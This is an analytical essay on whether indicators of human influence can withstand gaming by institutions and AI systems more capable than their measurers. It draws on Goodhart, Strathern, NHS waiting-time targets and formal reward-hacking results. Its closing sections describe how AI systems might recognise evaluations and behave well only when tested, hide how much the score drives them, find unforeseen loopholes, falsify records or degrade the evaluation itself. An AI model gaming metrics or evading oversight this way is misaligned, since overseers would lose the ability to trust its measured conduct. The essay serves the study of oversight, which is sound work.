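# Can any set of indicators resist optimizers more capable than the people who measure them?

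## What would it mean for an indicator of human influence to resist gaming?

An indicator is a quantity that people measure by a fixed procedure and treat as evidence of something they cannot observe directly. Exam grades are indicators of learning, and waiting times are indicators of how well a hospital serves its patients. Once pay, funding or reputation depends on an indicator, people have a reason to game it, which means improving the number without improving what it stands for. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to lose its value as evidence once people use it as a target.

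Some researchers now want indicators of how much influence people keep over their economies, governments and cultures as AI systems take over more of the work and decisions. Human influence here means the degree to which what people want and decide changes what institutions and societies do, which is much harder to observe than a hospital queue. The institutions and AI systems being monitored may come to understand the indicators better than the designers do, and it is an open question whether monitoring can still work if that happens.

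### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing it. The paper offers two reasons why economies, states and cultures currently give people a fair amount of what they want. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also cannot run without human labor and thought, which protects people even when nobody is steering. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has reason to educate them and avoid enraging them. Rentier states, which live on oil income and similar rents, need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them.

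If AI systems replace the workers, officials and artists, people lose both kinds of leverage. Losses in one area also spread to the others. A company that profits from replacing its staff can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. A government that makes up for lost wages with welfare payments gains economic power over citizens who no longer fund it. This can happen without anyone planning it, because firms that insist on strict human oversight fall behind firms that don't, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become irreversible and might even end in human extinction.

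They argue from incentives and historical analogy, and they acknowledge that the most obvious statistic, labor's share of US GDP, had stayed near 60 percent for over a century when they wrote. But they warn that the usual statistics could look good even as human influence declined. In the milder version of their scenario, which they call relative disempowerment, people stay rich in absolute terms, GDP grows quickly, crime falls and public services run well, while people shape fewer and fewer of the decisions.

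Kulveit and colleagues call for new indicators, arguing that an effective response to gradual disempowerment requires people to detect and quantify the loss of human influence. They in effect list how to measure whether an intervention works among the open research problems. They also admit a basic obstacle, that for many of the systems involved nobody has an external reference point to compare a measurement against. An early dashboard, the website *Tracking AI Influence*, already gathers metrics of AI's role in the economy, culture and the state, and cites gradual disempowerment as its reason.

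### Candidate indicators and their blind spots

Three of the following four candidates come from Kulveit and colleagues, in some cases with slightly different wording. The last is a natural addition.

- Labor's share of national income. This is easy to compute and has a long history, but it is a measure of who gets paid, and a firm can keep a large payroll while software chooses its suppliers, investments and new hires. Pay can also mislead on timing. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before automation is complete, so anyone watching wages would see good news for much of the approach.
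- The share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Everything here hangs on who counts as the decision-maker. A director who signs every recommendation that a system produces is, on paper, a human deciding. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in politics, with legislators who formally vote but rely on AI advice about which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law is.
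- The share of widely consumed books, songs, videos and news that humans make. A human author may be writing mainly to please a recommendation algorithm, or may accept most of the phrasing that an assistant suggests. The count would stay high in both cases.
- The share of consequential decisions that a person can reverse. This comes closer to influence than the others do, because it is about power over outcomes. It leaves out whether anyone has the time, knowledge or motive to use that power. If nobody has overturned a benefits decision in five years, the claimants may be content, or they may have learned that appeals go nowhere.

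*Gradual Disempowerment* includes a research question that applies to the whole list, which is how to distinguish AI that augments a person's judgment from AI that displaces it. A doctor who thinks harder because of an AI's second opinion can generate the same records as one who has stopped thinking.

The obvious remedy is to read several indicators together as an indicator set, so that one may catch what another misses. A set has better coverage than any of its members, meaning that it observes a larger share of what matters. Whether any finite set can cover enough is a question for formal theory. Even good coverage only deals with accidental blind spots, though, and some parties will have an interest in the result.

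### Who would push the numbers

An optimizer is any person, organization, AI system or selection process that pushes an indicator in a preferred direction. Firms and public agencies that use AI are the most familiar kind. Kulveit and colleagues note that limits on AI's role will often sacrifice value, and that the incentive to get around a limit grows with the value it sacrifices. Suppose a regulator caps the share of decisions a bank may leave to software. The bank can redesign its lending around human judgment, which is slow and expensive, or it can hire a few people to click "approve", which also satisfies the cap.

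AI systems can be optimizers too. A system instructed to keep its company's oversight score high will search for ways to do that, and it may find some that no manager would have thought of or wanted. It can do this without hostile goals, as long as it has a target and some ability. A system with aims of its own would have a further motive.

Competition can also act as an optimizer, without anyone intending to game the indicator. Suppose investors favor companies with good human-influence scores. Companies whose habits happen to produce good scores attract capital and grow, and the rest shrink or copy them. After some years, most of the surviving companies score well, some because they gave people real influence and others because they stumbled on a reporting practice that inflates their scores. The investors have selected for both without distinguishing them. Competition is the kind of optimizer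 that best fits gradual disempowerment, since local incentives drive that scenario rather than anyone's scheme.

The people who measure an indicator may also game it. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that reads as Goodhart's own, points out that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it. To claim success, they may change their own behavior or go easy on a regulated party when they notice manipulation. A government that had promised to protect human influence would have the same incentive.

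### From Goodhart to Strathern

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In that setting, a central bank notices that the quantity of money moves together with spending or prices, and it tries to control prices by controlling money. Banks and borrowers respond by finding other instruments that do the same job, and the old relationship stops holding. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) connects Goodhart's law with the failure of Britain's money-supply targets to control inflation in the 1980s, which made the law look prescient. In an interview that Radix UK's *Big data* reports, Goodhart called it "a throwaway line in a speech" that had become better known than his serious articles.

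The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related claim in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more apt it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Manheim and Garrabrant write in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) that Campbell arguably has scholarly precedence, and versions of his idea do go back to 1969. The blogger alexwlchan writes in *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different* that Goodhart described what happens to the value of the measure, while Campbell also described social pressure and the damage it does. Campbell's version is more worrying for human influence, because a corrupting indicator might take away some of the influence people had, whereas a bad one might leave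 them ignorant.

The popular wording of Goodhart's law came two decades later, from a different field. In a 1996 essay on the history of accountability, Keith Hoskin treated the law as a general feature of modern institutions, not just of monetary policy. Wikipedia's *Goodhart's law* quotes him calling it the "inevitable corollary" of accountability. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern drew on Hoskin in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), a paper about British universities, and wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less an employer can learn from it about any particular student.

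The wording became more absolute over time. Goodhart wrote that regularities "tend" to collapse. Campbell's law is a matter of degree. More use of an indicator brings more corruption, which implies that lower stakes (what the measured party gains or loses when the indicator moves) should bring less. Strathern's fuller argument is more interesting than her slogan, in which the measure simply "ceases" to be good. Taken literally, the slogan would settle the question about human influence, because any indicator that mattered would be useless.

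### Auditing the universities

From the late 1980s, British funding bodies used peer review to grade university departments' research every few years, and tied funding to the grades. By the 1990s this was called the Research Assessment Exercise, and universities also underwent separate reviews of their teaching and internal procedures. In *The Tyranny of Transparency*, Strathern (2000) asks how such scrutiny affects an institution.

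Strathern argues that audit starts from the assumption that a university is first of all an organization whose performance outsiders can observe. To make its performance observable, the university has to describe itself in suitable terms, so it writes mission statements, codes of good practice and records of its own procedures. Staff begin to manage by these descriptions, which then become part of how the university works. Strathern cites an approving 1996 article in a management magazine about universities adapting their policies to do as well as possible in the research assessment. She argues that whatever the descriptions leave out loses standing, including trust between colleagues, skills that nobody can write down, and research whose value takes several generations of scholars to appear. She suspects that the pressure to publish had already produced many hurried journals and bloated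 publishers' lists.

Her clearest illustration, which she takes from the organization theorist Haridimos Tsoukas, comes from local government. In 1993 British councils had to start publishing 152 performance indicators. The indicator for helping elderly people with their meals was the number of home helps, the care workers who bring food to the house. Some elderly people would have preferred a freezer and a microwave, but a council that gave them these would not have raised its score. It could do that only by providing more home helps, which these people wanted less.

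Nobody in this story falsifies anything, and the count of home helps may be accurate. Falsification, which alters the data or the measuring process, is only one form of gaming, and auditors know to look for it. Strathern describes sincere people who reorganize their work around a description until the description is true and they have lost sight of the original purpose. The same could happen with an indicator of human influence. If regulators counted the human review steps in an agency's procedures, the agency might add review steps, train staff in them and report on them proudly. The reports would all be correct, but people would have no more effect on what the agency does.

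Strathern interprets audit here but does not measure how much harm it did. She says she has no anthropological study of universities to support her picture of how research organizations really function, and she borrows one of a music research institute in France. She also gives little attention to what audit may have improved. The English health service is a better place to look for improvements, because a comparison was possible there.

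### Waiting times in English hospitals

In 2001 the Department of Health began publishing annual star ratings for every health care organization in England. Each rating summarized about 50 kinds of targets and gave most weight to a few key ones, such as maximum waiting times. Managers of organizations that did badly faced public shaming and a higher risk of losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood called this regime "targets and terror". Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services but no star ratings, which made them a natural control group.

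The reported improvements were large. At the end of March 2003, almost no patient in England had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 percent of waiting patients in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland. The share of patients who spent over four hours in English emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004. The effect of higher stakes was especially clear in ambulance response times. Since 1996, ambulance services had had a target of reaching 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only about 40 percent. Once the target counted heavily in the star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70 percent.

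Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of gaming, and there was plenty:

- In a third of ambulance services, inspectors found signs that staff had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. An honest record shows a ragged decline in the number of calls as response times lengthen. The doctored ones had a spike at eight minutes.
- Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until the emergency department could be sure of seeing them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and reclassified them as beds.
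- Auditors who made spot checks at 41 hospital organizations found reporting errors in 19 of them and deliberate misreporting of waiting lists in three.
- One major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

When a hospital reported that it had met its targets, the government could not tell whether it had improved all round, improved on the targets while neglecting everything else, met the letter of a target while defeating its purpose, or made the number up. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was real. Nobody had audited the data systematically, and much of the evidence of gaming had surfaced by chance. They also suspected that honest managers would start gaming once they saw it rewarded and learned that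 abstaining put them at a disadvantage.

Their own figures already contain a hint that some of the improvement was real. In independent surveys, the share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours in emergency departments was much lower than the official figure, but it rose too, from 69 percent in 2002/03 to 77 percent in 2004/05.

*Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) provides stronger evidence. It uses a difference-in-differences design to compare how the proportion of people on the waiting list who had waited more than 6, 9 or 12 months changed in England and Scotland over the same period. If the two countries would otherwise have moved in parallel, the difference between those changes is the effect of the policy. The English regime reduced long waits relative to Scotland in both published and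 unpublished data, but the size of the effect depended on which data were used, which is a reason for some caution.

The University of Bristol's summary of the same research, *Do Waiting time targets work?*, reports that shorter waits also fell, although the policy did not focus on them. That counts against one common form of gaming, in which hospitals prioritize patients who are about to breach the limit and let everyone else wait longer. In a later published debate, *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, Bevan (2009) himself answered no and argued that the targets had brought real improvements in care.

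So the waiting-time measure became a target that careers depended on, and it still provided some accurate information about waiting. Strathern's sentence is false in this case if "ceases" means that all the information disappears. But this is far from showing that the targets were good for patients overall, because a comparison of waiting lists doesn't include the harm to eye patients whose follow-ups the hospital cancelled.

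Hospital waiting times are also a favorable case for targets. *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) suggests that targets may work where there is considerable consensus that performance needs to improve, and few people defended year-long waits for surgery. A wait also has a start date and an end date that the patient knows. Human influence has neither advantage, because many firms would do better with less of it and a person who has lost some may not notice.

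### Three degrees of resistance

Based on the hospital record, "resisting gaming" could mean meeting any of three standards, and an indicator can meet one while failing another.

In the most modest sense, an indicator of human influence resists gaming if it stays informative after every optimizer has had time to respond to the stakes. It is informative if actual human influence is higher on average when the indicator is high than when it is low. An indicator can meet this standard despite some gaming and a large loss of accuracy. English waiting times seem to have met it. A count of human signatures on AI recommendations would probably fail, since companies with real oversight and companies with none would soon report the same number.

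A second standard is that measurers can detect gaming, which means finding out, reliably and in time to act, that a particular reading is false or hollow. Inspectors recognized the spike at eight minutes as a sign of gaming by the ambulance services because they knew what an honest distribution looks like, and the patient surveys came from people the hospitals did not control. Detection nearly always needs a second source of this kind. This standard therefore suffers most from the obstacle that Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, the lack of any external reference point for how well a society follows its members' wishes. Where numbers offer no second source, the professional judgment of inspectors might.

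The most demanding standard is that gaming an indicator costs more than earning a good score honestly. Then even a company that cares only about the score will earn it, and nobody needs to detect cheating. Most of the hospital indicators fell far short of this. Reaching a patient faster takes more crews and vehicles, while changing a recorded time from 8 minutes 20 seconds to 7 minutes 59 takes one clerk. How hard a fake is to make also depends on who is making it. A forgery that would strain a hospital's records office might be trivial for an AI system that can write ten thousand consistent records in an afternoon, so an indicator that meets this standard against one optimizer may fail it against a more capable one.

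## Does theory show that every finite set of indicators must fail?

Any set of indicators is finite, but the things people care about in a hospital or a government may be endless. Several mathematical results start from this mismatch and show that an incomplete set of indicators distorts the behavior of anyone who responds to it. Depending on the model, the distortion destroys anywhere from a few percent of what people value to all of it, and these differences come from assumptions that have little to do with the number of indicators.

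### Effort follows the score

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who hires someone to do several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If a nurse with limited hours earns a bonus for every patient she discharges, each half hour she spends calming a frightened patient costs her money, so even an honest nurse moves effort from the unmeasured task to the measured one. The model can explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when good, objective measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives. A fixed wage removes the incentive of the bonus but leaves the nurse free to divide her time sensibly, provided she has some other reason to do the job well.

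Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, a preprint from March, apply this result to AI. "Reward hacking" is the machine-learning term for gaming by an AI system, and the score that the system earns in training or testing takes the place of the nurse's bonus. They begin with four axioms that they think no researcher in the field should want to deny:

- The quality of the work has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and brevity.
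- The evaluation has fewer dimensions than the quality it evaluates.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation. If it didn't, training would have no effect.
- The agent has limited resources, so effort on one dimension leaves less for the others.

The result depends heavily on a further assumption, that a share λ of the agent's motive comes from the score and the rest comes from having absorbed the aims of the people it works for. Let w be how much a dimension matters to those people and r the reward that the score gives for it. The agent then behaves as if each dimension had a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it and only (1 − λ)w if it does not. In principle, researchers could estimate λ by comparing how the agent behaves with and without evaluation.

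Under Proposition 1, whenever λ is strictly between 0 and 1, the agent puts no more effort into any unmeasured dimension than would be best, and normally less, so the overall result is worse than it could have been. The proof uses the ratio of each dimension's effective weight to its true weight, which is 1 − λ for an unmeasured dimension and 1 − λ plus a positive term for a measured one. Unmeasured dimensions therefore have the lowest ratio, and an agent with a fixed budget shifts effort away from them. This happens regardless of the training method, which is why Wang and Huang call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug".

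### A worked example

Suppose three dimensions matter equally and indicators cover two of them, each with a reward weight of 1. The agent has 3 units of effort, and its output on each dimension is the square root of the effort it puts in, so returns diminish. The best plan puts one unit into each dimension, for a total output of 3. The agent's effective weights are 1, 1 and 1 − λ, and because output is the square root of effort, it divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights.

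| Share of motive from the score | Effort on the two measured dimensions | Effort on the unmeasured one | Score | Total output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 each | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0% |
| Half | 1.33 each | 0.33 | 2.31 | 2.89 | 4% |
| Nine tenths | 1.49 each | 0.01 | 2.44 | 2.57 | 14% |
| All | 1.50 each | 0 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 18% |

Some loss is certain if the score matters to the agent at all, but the loss can be small. An agent that gets half its motivation from the score still delivers 96 percent of the best result, and one that cares only about the score still delivers 82 percent.

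The score column is more troubling than the losses, because the score rises as total output falls. If four organizations differed only in their motives, a regulator who ranked them by score would put them in exactly the wrong order. If they had the same motives and different resources, the ranking would be right, since an organization with more effort to spend does better on everything. So the indicator is informative when organizations differ mainly in what they can do, but misleading when they differ mainly in how much they care about the score. All the readings in the table are true, because the model doesn't include falsification. Wang and Huang only conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would begin to degrade the evaluation itself.

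Even the small certain loss depends on the agent responding smoothly to every incentive. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models AI agents that can divert capacity away from useful work, and an agent that puts only a small weight on passing evaluations may not divert any. But once enough other agents divert capacity to make shared losses likely, useful work earns less, and the same small weight can be enough to justify diverting capacity too. Bevan and Hood suspected something similar of honest hospital managers.

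### What coverage has to cover

The indicators in the worked example covered two thirds of the dimensions. If the agent cares only about the score, the loss grows quickly as coverage shrinks, from 42 percent when indicators cover one dimension in three to 68 percent for one in ten and 90 percent for one in a hundred. If half the agent's motive comes from elsewhere, the loss falls as coverage shrinks, from about 6 percent at one in three to 4 percent at one in ten and less than 1 percent at one in a hundred. A single indicator among a hundred dimensions draws only a little of this agent's effort, and the agent spreads the rest sensibly.

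That bears on Wang and Huang's other main claim, that evaluations cover a shrinking share of an AI agent's quality as it gains tools such as search engines, databases and payment systems, unless spending on evaluation grows fast enough. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality (does the agent use it properly?), and each pair of tools that interact adds another (does the output of one suit the input of the other?). Ten tools that all interact have at least 55 dimensions, and a hundred have at least 5,050. If evaluators add five checks for every tool, they cover at most 91 percent of the dimensions with ten tools and at most 10 percent with a hundred. Coverage tends to zero as tools are added unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of their number, and Wang and Huang say that no deployed system has shown such growth.

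The arithmetic is sound if every interaction counts equally. If a few interactions carry most of the risk, evaluators can check those and still cover most of what matters. It does not follow that reward hacking must get worse without limit. Wang and Huang base that conclusion on the claim that distortion always increases as coverage falls. They cite Proposition 1 for this, but it compares an agent with the ideal, not one level of coverage with another. In the worked example, with the reward per measured dimension held fixed and nine tenths of the motive coming from the score, the loss falls from 42 percent when one dimension in ten is measured to 23 percent when one in a hundred is. Shrinking coverage is most dangerous when only the score restrains the agent.

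A single overall judgment might avoid this problem by taking in everything at once. Wang and Huang answer that a single number has one dimension, so it is the least informative evaluation possible. Their answer confuses how many numbers an evaluation produces with how many things affect them. In their own model, the value of the work to the people who want it is a single number, a weighted sum of all the dimensions, and an agent scored on exactly that number would do what those people want. The proof applies only if some dimensions have no effect on the score at all. Patient survival, for example, is one number, but it is affected by every mistake that kills patients, including mistakes nobody had thought to list.

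So omission causes the distortion, and a finite set can in principle omit nothing. This helps little with measuring human influence, since nobody knows how to compute the ideal number. Spillovers help more. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the distortion shrinks when effort on a measured dimension also improves an unmeasured one, although it doesn't vanish unless the two move together perfectly. Designers therefore gain most from indicators that an organization can't easily raise without also improving other things. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), which studies AI systems trained to satisfy many requirements at once, points out that near-duplicates add little. The same paper says it is still an open question when success on a finite sample of requirements carries over to others.

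### How far the unmeasured can fall

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches much more pessimistic conclusions from a similar starting point. A person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. The attributes compete for resources, and the robot pursues only its objective. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute that the objective leaves out ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could improve its score by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes, so it would not have settled.

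The paper's example is a system that ranks online content. The designer wants to maximize the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Because space and attention are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, and no value can fall below zero. The best arrangement gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the system maximizes only revenue and engagement, those two reach about 7.1 each and the others fall to zero. The total is then 14.1, a loss of 29 percent.

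A limit on the sum of squares is equivalent to a fixed budget of effort in which each attribute grows as the square root of the effort spent on it. The ranking system is therefore like the agent in the worked example, but with four dimensions instead of three, half of them measured, and the score as its only objective. The catastrophic results come from letting the unmeasured attributes fall far below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for any level of total value, the robot will end below it if an unmeasured attribute has a low enough minimum. Their proof also requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for this to hold.

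The harm an incomplete set of indicators can do thus depends on how much people can lose when it omits something. If it omits some aspect of customer service, that aspect can at worst disappear. Losing human influence is worse, because people who lose enough of it may be unable to get it back, and everything else they value may then depend on systems they can't steer.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the disaster requires a fixed objective. Suppose the person replaces the objective at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most at that moment. In the ranking example these are the scarcest ones, so if diversity has suffered, the next objective includes diversity. Total value then improves at every step, as long as the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the person's reviews. If the robot can also leave unmentioned attributes untouched during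 each step, an objective with only two attributes at a time is enough to reach the best possible state. A small indicator set that people keep revising can therefore outperform a much larger one that they never revise. The proof assumes that people can see which attributes have become scarce, and that the robot does not prevent them from changing its objective.

Including every attribute from the beginning limits the damage but does not rule it out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only objectives with something missing, whereas a simplified objective might include everything but weigh it wrongly. The paper then shows that wrong weights can also do harm. A restaurant manager who cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may still sacrifice satisfaction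 entirely if meals have a high enough weight. The manager will at least end in a state where nobody could improve one attribute without giving up some of another, so the worst outcome is the worst of those efficient states.

Elsewhere Cross and colleagues consider objectives that match human values almost everywhere. Their example is a railway junction with four possible switch settings. The controlling system agrees with people about three of them but gives its highest rating to the fourth, in which two trains collide. They prove that in a continuous world such an objective always exists, however small the permitted disagreement. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a less contrived case, where a small mistaken reward for reaching an intermediate state leads an agent to stay there instead of going on to its goal. These results show that an indicator can be right in nearly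 every test and still be unsafe. But Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only that catastrophic objectives exist, and have not estimated how often training would produce one.

### When gaming is impossible

The right indicator might make gaming impossible. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call an indicator unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the real goal. Whether an indicator qualifies depends on what the optimizer can do. In their setting, the optimizer chooses a policy, which is a rule for how to act in each situation.

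In an invented example, an agency can subject automated decisions to no human review, advisory review or binding review, which give people real influence of 1, 2 and 3 respectively. A cruder indicator is 1, 1 and 2 for the same options. If the agency has to choose one procedure for all its decisions, no change that raises the indicator can reduce people's influence. The indicator is therefore unhackable, even though it ignores the difference between no review and advisory review.

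If the indicator is calculated the same way but the agency can now mix procedures, the agency replaces advisory review with review that is binding for 40 percent of decisions and abolished for the other 60 percent. The indicator rises from 1 to 1.4, while influence falls from 2 to 1.8.

Skalse and colleagues show that this is general. If the optimizer can choose any policy, including random mixtures, an unhackable indicator must either be constant, and so useless, or rank policies exactly as the real goal does. If the optimizer can choose only from a finite set of policies, there are useful unhackable indicators that aren't equivalent to the goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second theorem by adding a mild condition on the set of policies.

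For an indicator of human influence, this suggests restricting what organizations may do as well as improving what regulators measure. A rule that every benefits decision must go through the same procedure would have prevented the agency's trick without any new data. However, a more capable optimizer tends to find options that nobody anticipated.

The impossibility result also uses a very demanding standard. A single harmful swap among all possible policies makes an indicator hackable, even if no real organization would think of that swap or the harm would be tiny. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" for that reason. English waiting-time figures did not come close to meeting this standard, yet they seem to have stayed informative.

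### Extreme errors

Other results concern what happens when people select more and more strictly on an imperfect measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the measure as the goal plus an error. For example, a government might score thousands of companies for human influence and give contracts only to those with the top scores. Some of these companies would be excellent, and others would have large errors in their favor. As the government becomes choosier, the balance between the two depends on the tails of the distributions of the goal and the error, or how often extreme values occur. Human height has a thin tail, since nobody is three times as tall as average, while wealth has a heavy tail, since some people are thousands of times as rich as average.

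Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish four outcomes:

- No Goodhart effect. The measure stays informative among the top scorers, and the goal approaches its maximum. This happens if the goal has a heavy tail and the errors have a thin one.
- Benign. The measure gradually stops distinguishing between top scorers, but the goal still approaches its maximum. This happens if both follow a normal distribution and the goal varies more than the errors do.
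- Weak. The goal stalls somewhere below its maximum.
- Strong. The goal falls to its minimum while the measure keeps rising.

The weak case is less bad than it sounds. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's models, the goal (a company's true value) is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and errors follow an exponential distribution, so larger errors are rarer. Beyond a certain point, a higher score gives the government no more information about true value, and the measure has "ceased to be a good measure" in Strathern's sense. But if the average error is 0.05, the companies selected by then have an average true value of about 0.95, close to the maximum of 1, compared with 0.5 for a random choice.

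With heavier tails, harder selection does harm. If the errors follow a power law, as wealth roughly does, the average true value of the selected companies rises at first and then falls all the way back to what a random choice would give. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for this case is that even if the measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal, selecting fewer than about the top 14 percent can be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors and the same 0.99 correlation, their approximate formula implies that the government could usefully select as few as about one company in 50 billion. A high correlation in ordinary data is therefore very weak evidence of safety unless we also know how the errors behave at the extremes.

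These calculations assume that errors are independent of the goal. Selection can do worse than a random choice when errors depend on the goal, particularly when the largest errors occur where the goal's true value is worst. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which harder selection makes the goal infinitely bad. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a milder case in which the goal falls to zero. Oddly, it falls faster when the errors have a thinner tail, so the tail's thickness alone doesn't determine the outcome.

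Most candidate indicators of human influence are percentages, which limits how large their errors can be, but the limit depends on the true figure. A company whose true figure is 90 percent can overstate it by at most 10 points, while a company whose true figure is zero can overstate it by 100. This is the dangerous kind of dependence, because the worst companies can have the largest errors. The indicator's usefulness then depends on how many of the companies that report 100 percent are honest. If three quarters of them are, the indicator is still well worth having. If nearly all the honest companies report 80 and only the fakers report 100, picking the top scorers is worse than choosing companies at random.

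### Finding the breaking point

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know in advance at what point more optimization becomes harmful. Developers of general-purpose AI can't express what they really want mathematically, so they can't describe the gap between what they want and what they measure, which they would need to do to work out the tail of the gap's distribution. Maier and colleagues think the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default for such systems, because the gap can grow along any of the many dimensions that the measure leaves unconstrained. They conclude that developers need to limit how hard they optimize.

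The claim about prediction is convincing, and it applies at least as well to human influence as to AI training. The claim about the default is weaker, because an unknown tail is a reason for caution but not evidence that the tail is heavy. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems they rely on cover only specific families of distributions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that the known mechanisms of failure do not imply that every proxy becomes harmful, or that stronger optimization always makes things worse. It advises validating a proxy under the pressures it will face.

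This is possible because people who can't predict when an indicator will stop working may still notice when it does. Every year, a regulator could thoroughly investigate a random sample of the top-scoring companies. If their employees and customers had no more influence than those of companies with middling scores, the indicator would have stopped working for high scorers, and the regulator could change it or stop rewarding it. Researchers who train AI systems against a learned measure can do something similar if they keep a second, more trusted measure to compare it with. For human influence, the method works only if investigators can recognize influence when they examine a company closely, and if damage happens slowly enough for an annual investigation to find it while people can still reverse it.

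The limit that Maier and colleagues propose needs the same kind of evidence. They suggest stopping optimization early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting what the system can learn. But if nobody can locate the breaking point, developers can't work out from theory how large the margin should be, and would have to set it by repeatedly checking the effects of their optimization so far.

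## What changes when the measured are more capable than the measurers?

Greater capability does not by itself make an indicator worse. If the agent in the worked example has 12 units of effort instead of 3, its output on every dimension doubles, because output is the square root of effort. The total from an agent that cares only about the score rises from 2.45 to 4.9, and the best possible total rises from 3 to 6, so the loss stays at 18 percent.

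Anyone who claims that capability defeats measurement therefore needs a further premise about what the extra capability helps an actor do. It may help the actor find ways to raise its score that the designers did not foresee, recognize when someone is measuring it, or falsify the evidence. All three make gaming easier relative to honest work.

### Strategies the designers did not foresee

Suppose the agent that cares only about the score still has 3 units of effort, but discovers a trick that raises the score and produces nothing of value. For example, a company might learn which phrases make its oversight records look thorough. If effort on the trick adds three times as much to the score as the same effort on a measured dimension, the agent puts 2.45 units into the trick and only 0.27 into each measured dimension. Its score rises from 2.45 to 5.74, while its real output falls from 2.45 to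 1.04, 65 percent below the best possible. Even an agent that gets half its motivation from elsewhere now falls 32 percent short of the best possible output, compared with 4 percent before the trick.

If the agent became three times better at honest work as well, the score-driven version would lose 33 percent instead of 65. The loss depends on how good an actor is at gaming compared with how good it is at the job.

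Speed matters too, because designers can close a loophole once they find it. A regulator that revises its rules every year will usually be behind a company whose AI system finds a new loophole every week.

### Recognizing the measurement

Many indicators rely on samples. A regulator that inspects one in every hundred benefits decisions can draw conclusions about the other 99 only if the agency can't predict which one it will inspect. If the agency can predict this, it can get a perfect record by giving careful human review to that decision alone, which costs 99 percent less than reviewing all hundred.

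Carmakers have used software to cheat emissions tests. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) quotes the US Department of Justice on these "defeat devices", which reduced a vehicle's emissions during official tests and let the controls work less effectively the rest of the time. The engineers who wrote the software knew which test procedure it had to detect. Some AI systems can now recognize a test from context, so they may not need to know the procedure beforehand.

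Recognizing evaluation also lets an agent hide how much the score motivates it. To estimate that motivation, as Wang and Huang propose, researchers have to observe the agent while it thinks nobody is evaluating it. An agent that realizes it is still being evaluated will behave equally well whether or not the evaluation is apparent, so the estimate will be close to zero even if the agent cares only about the score.

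An agency's ability to recognize inspections is less dangerous when it is imperfect. If the agency spots nine inspections in ten and is careless when it doesn't spot one, inspectors who open 10 of its decisions will still see one careless decision on average.

### When spoiling the evaluation pays

Wang and Huang expect a qualitative change once an agent is capable enough to interfere with the evaluation. In what they call the Goodhart regime, the agent takes the evaluation as given and shifts effort toward whatever it covers. In the Campbell regime, the agent uses some of its resources to make the evaluation worse, for instance by producing work that evaluators find hard to assess.

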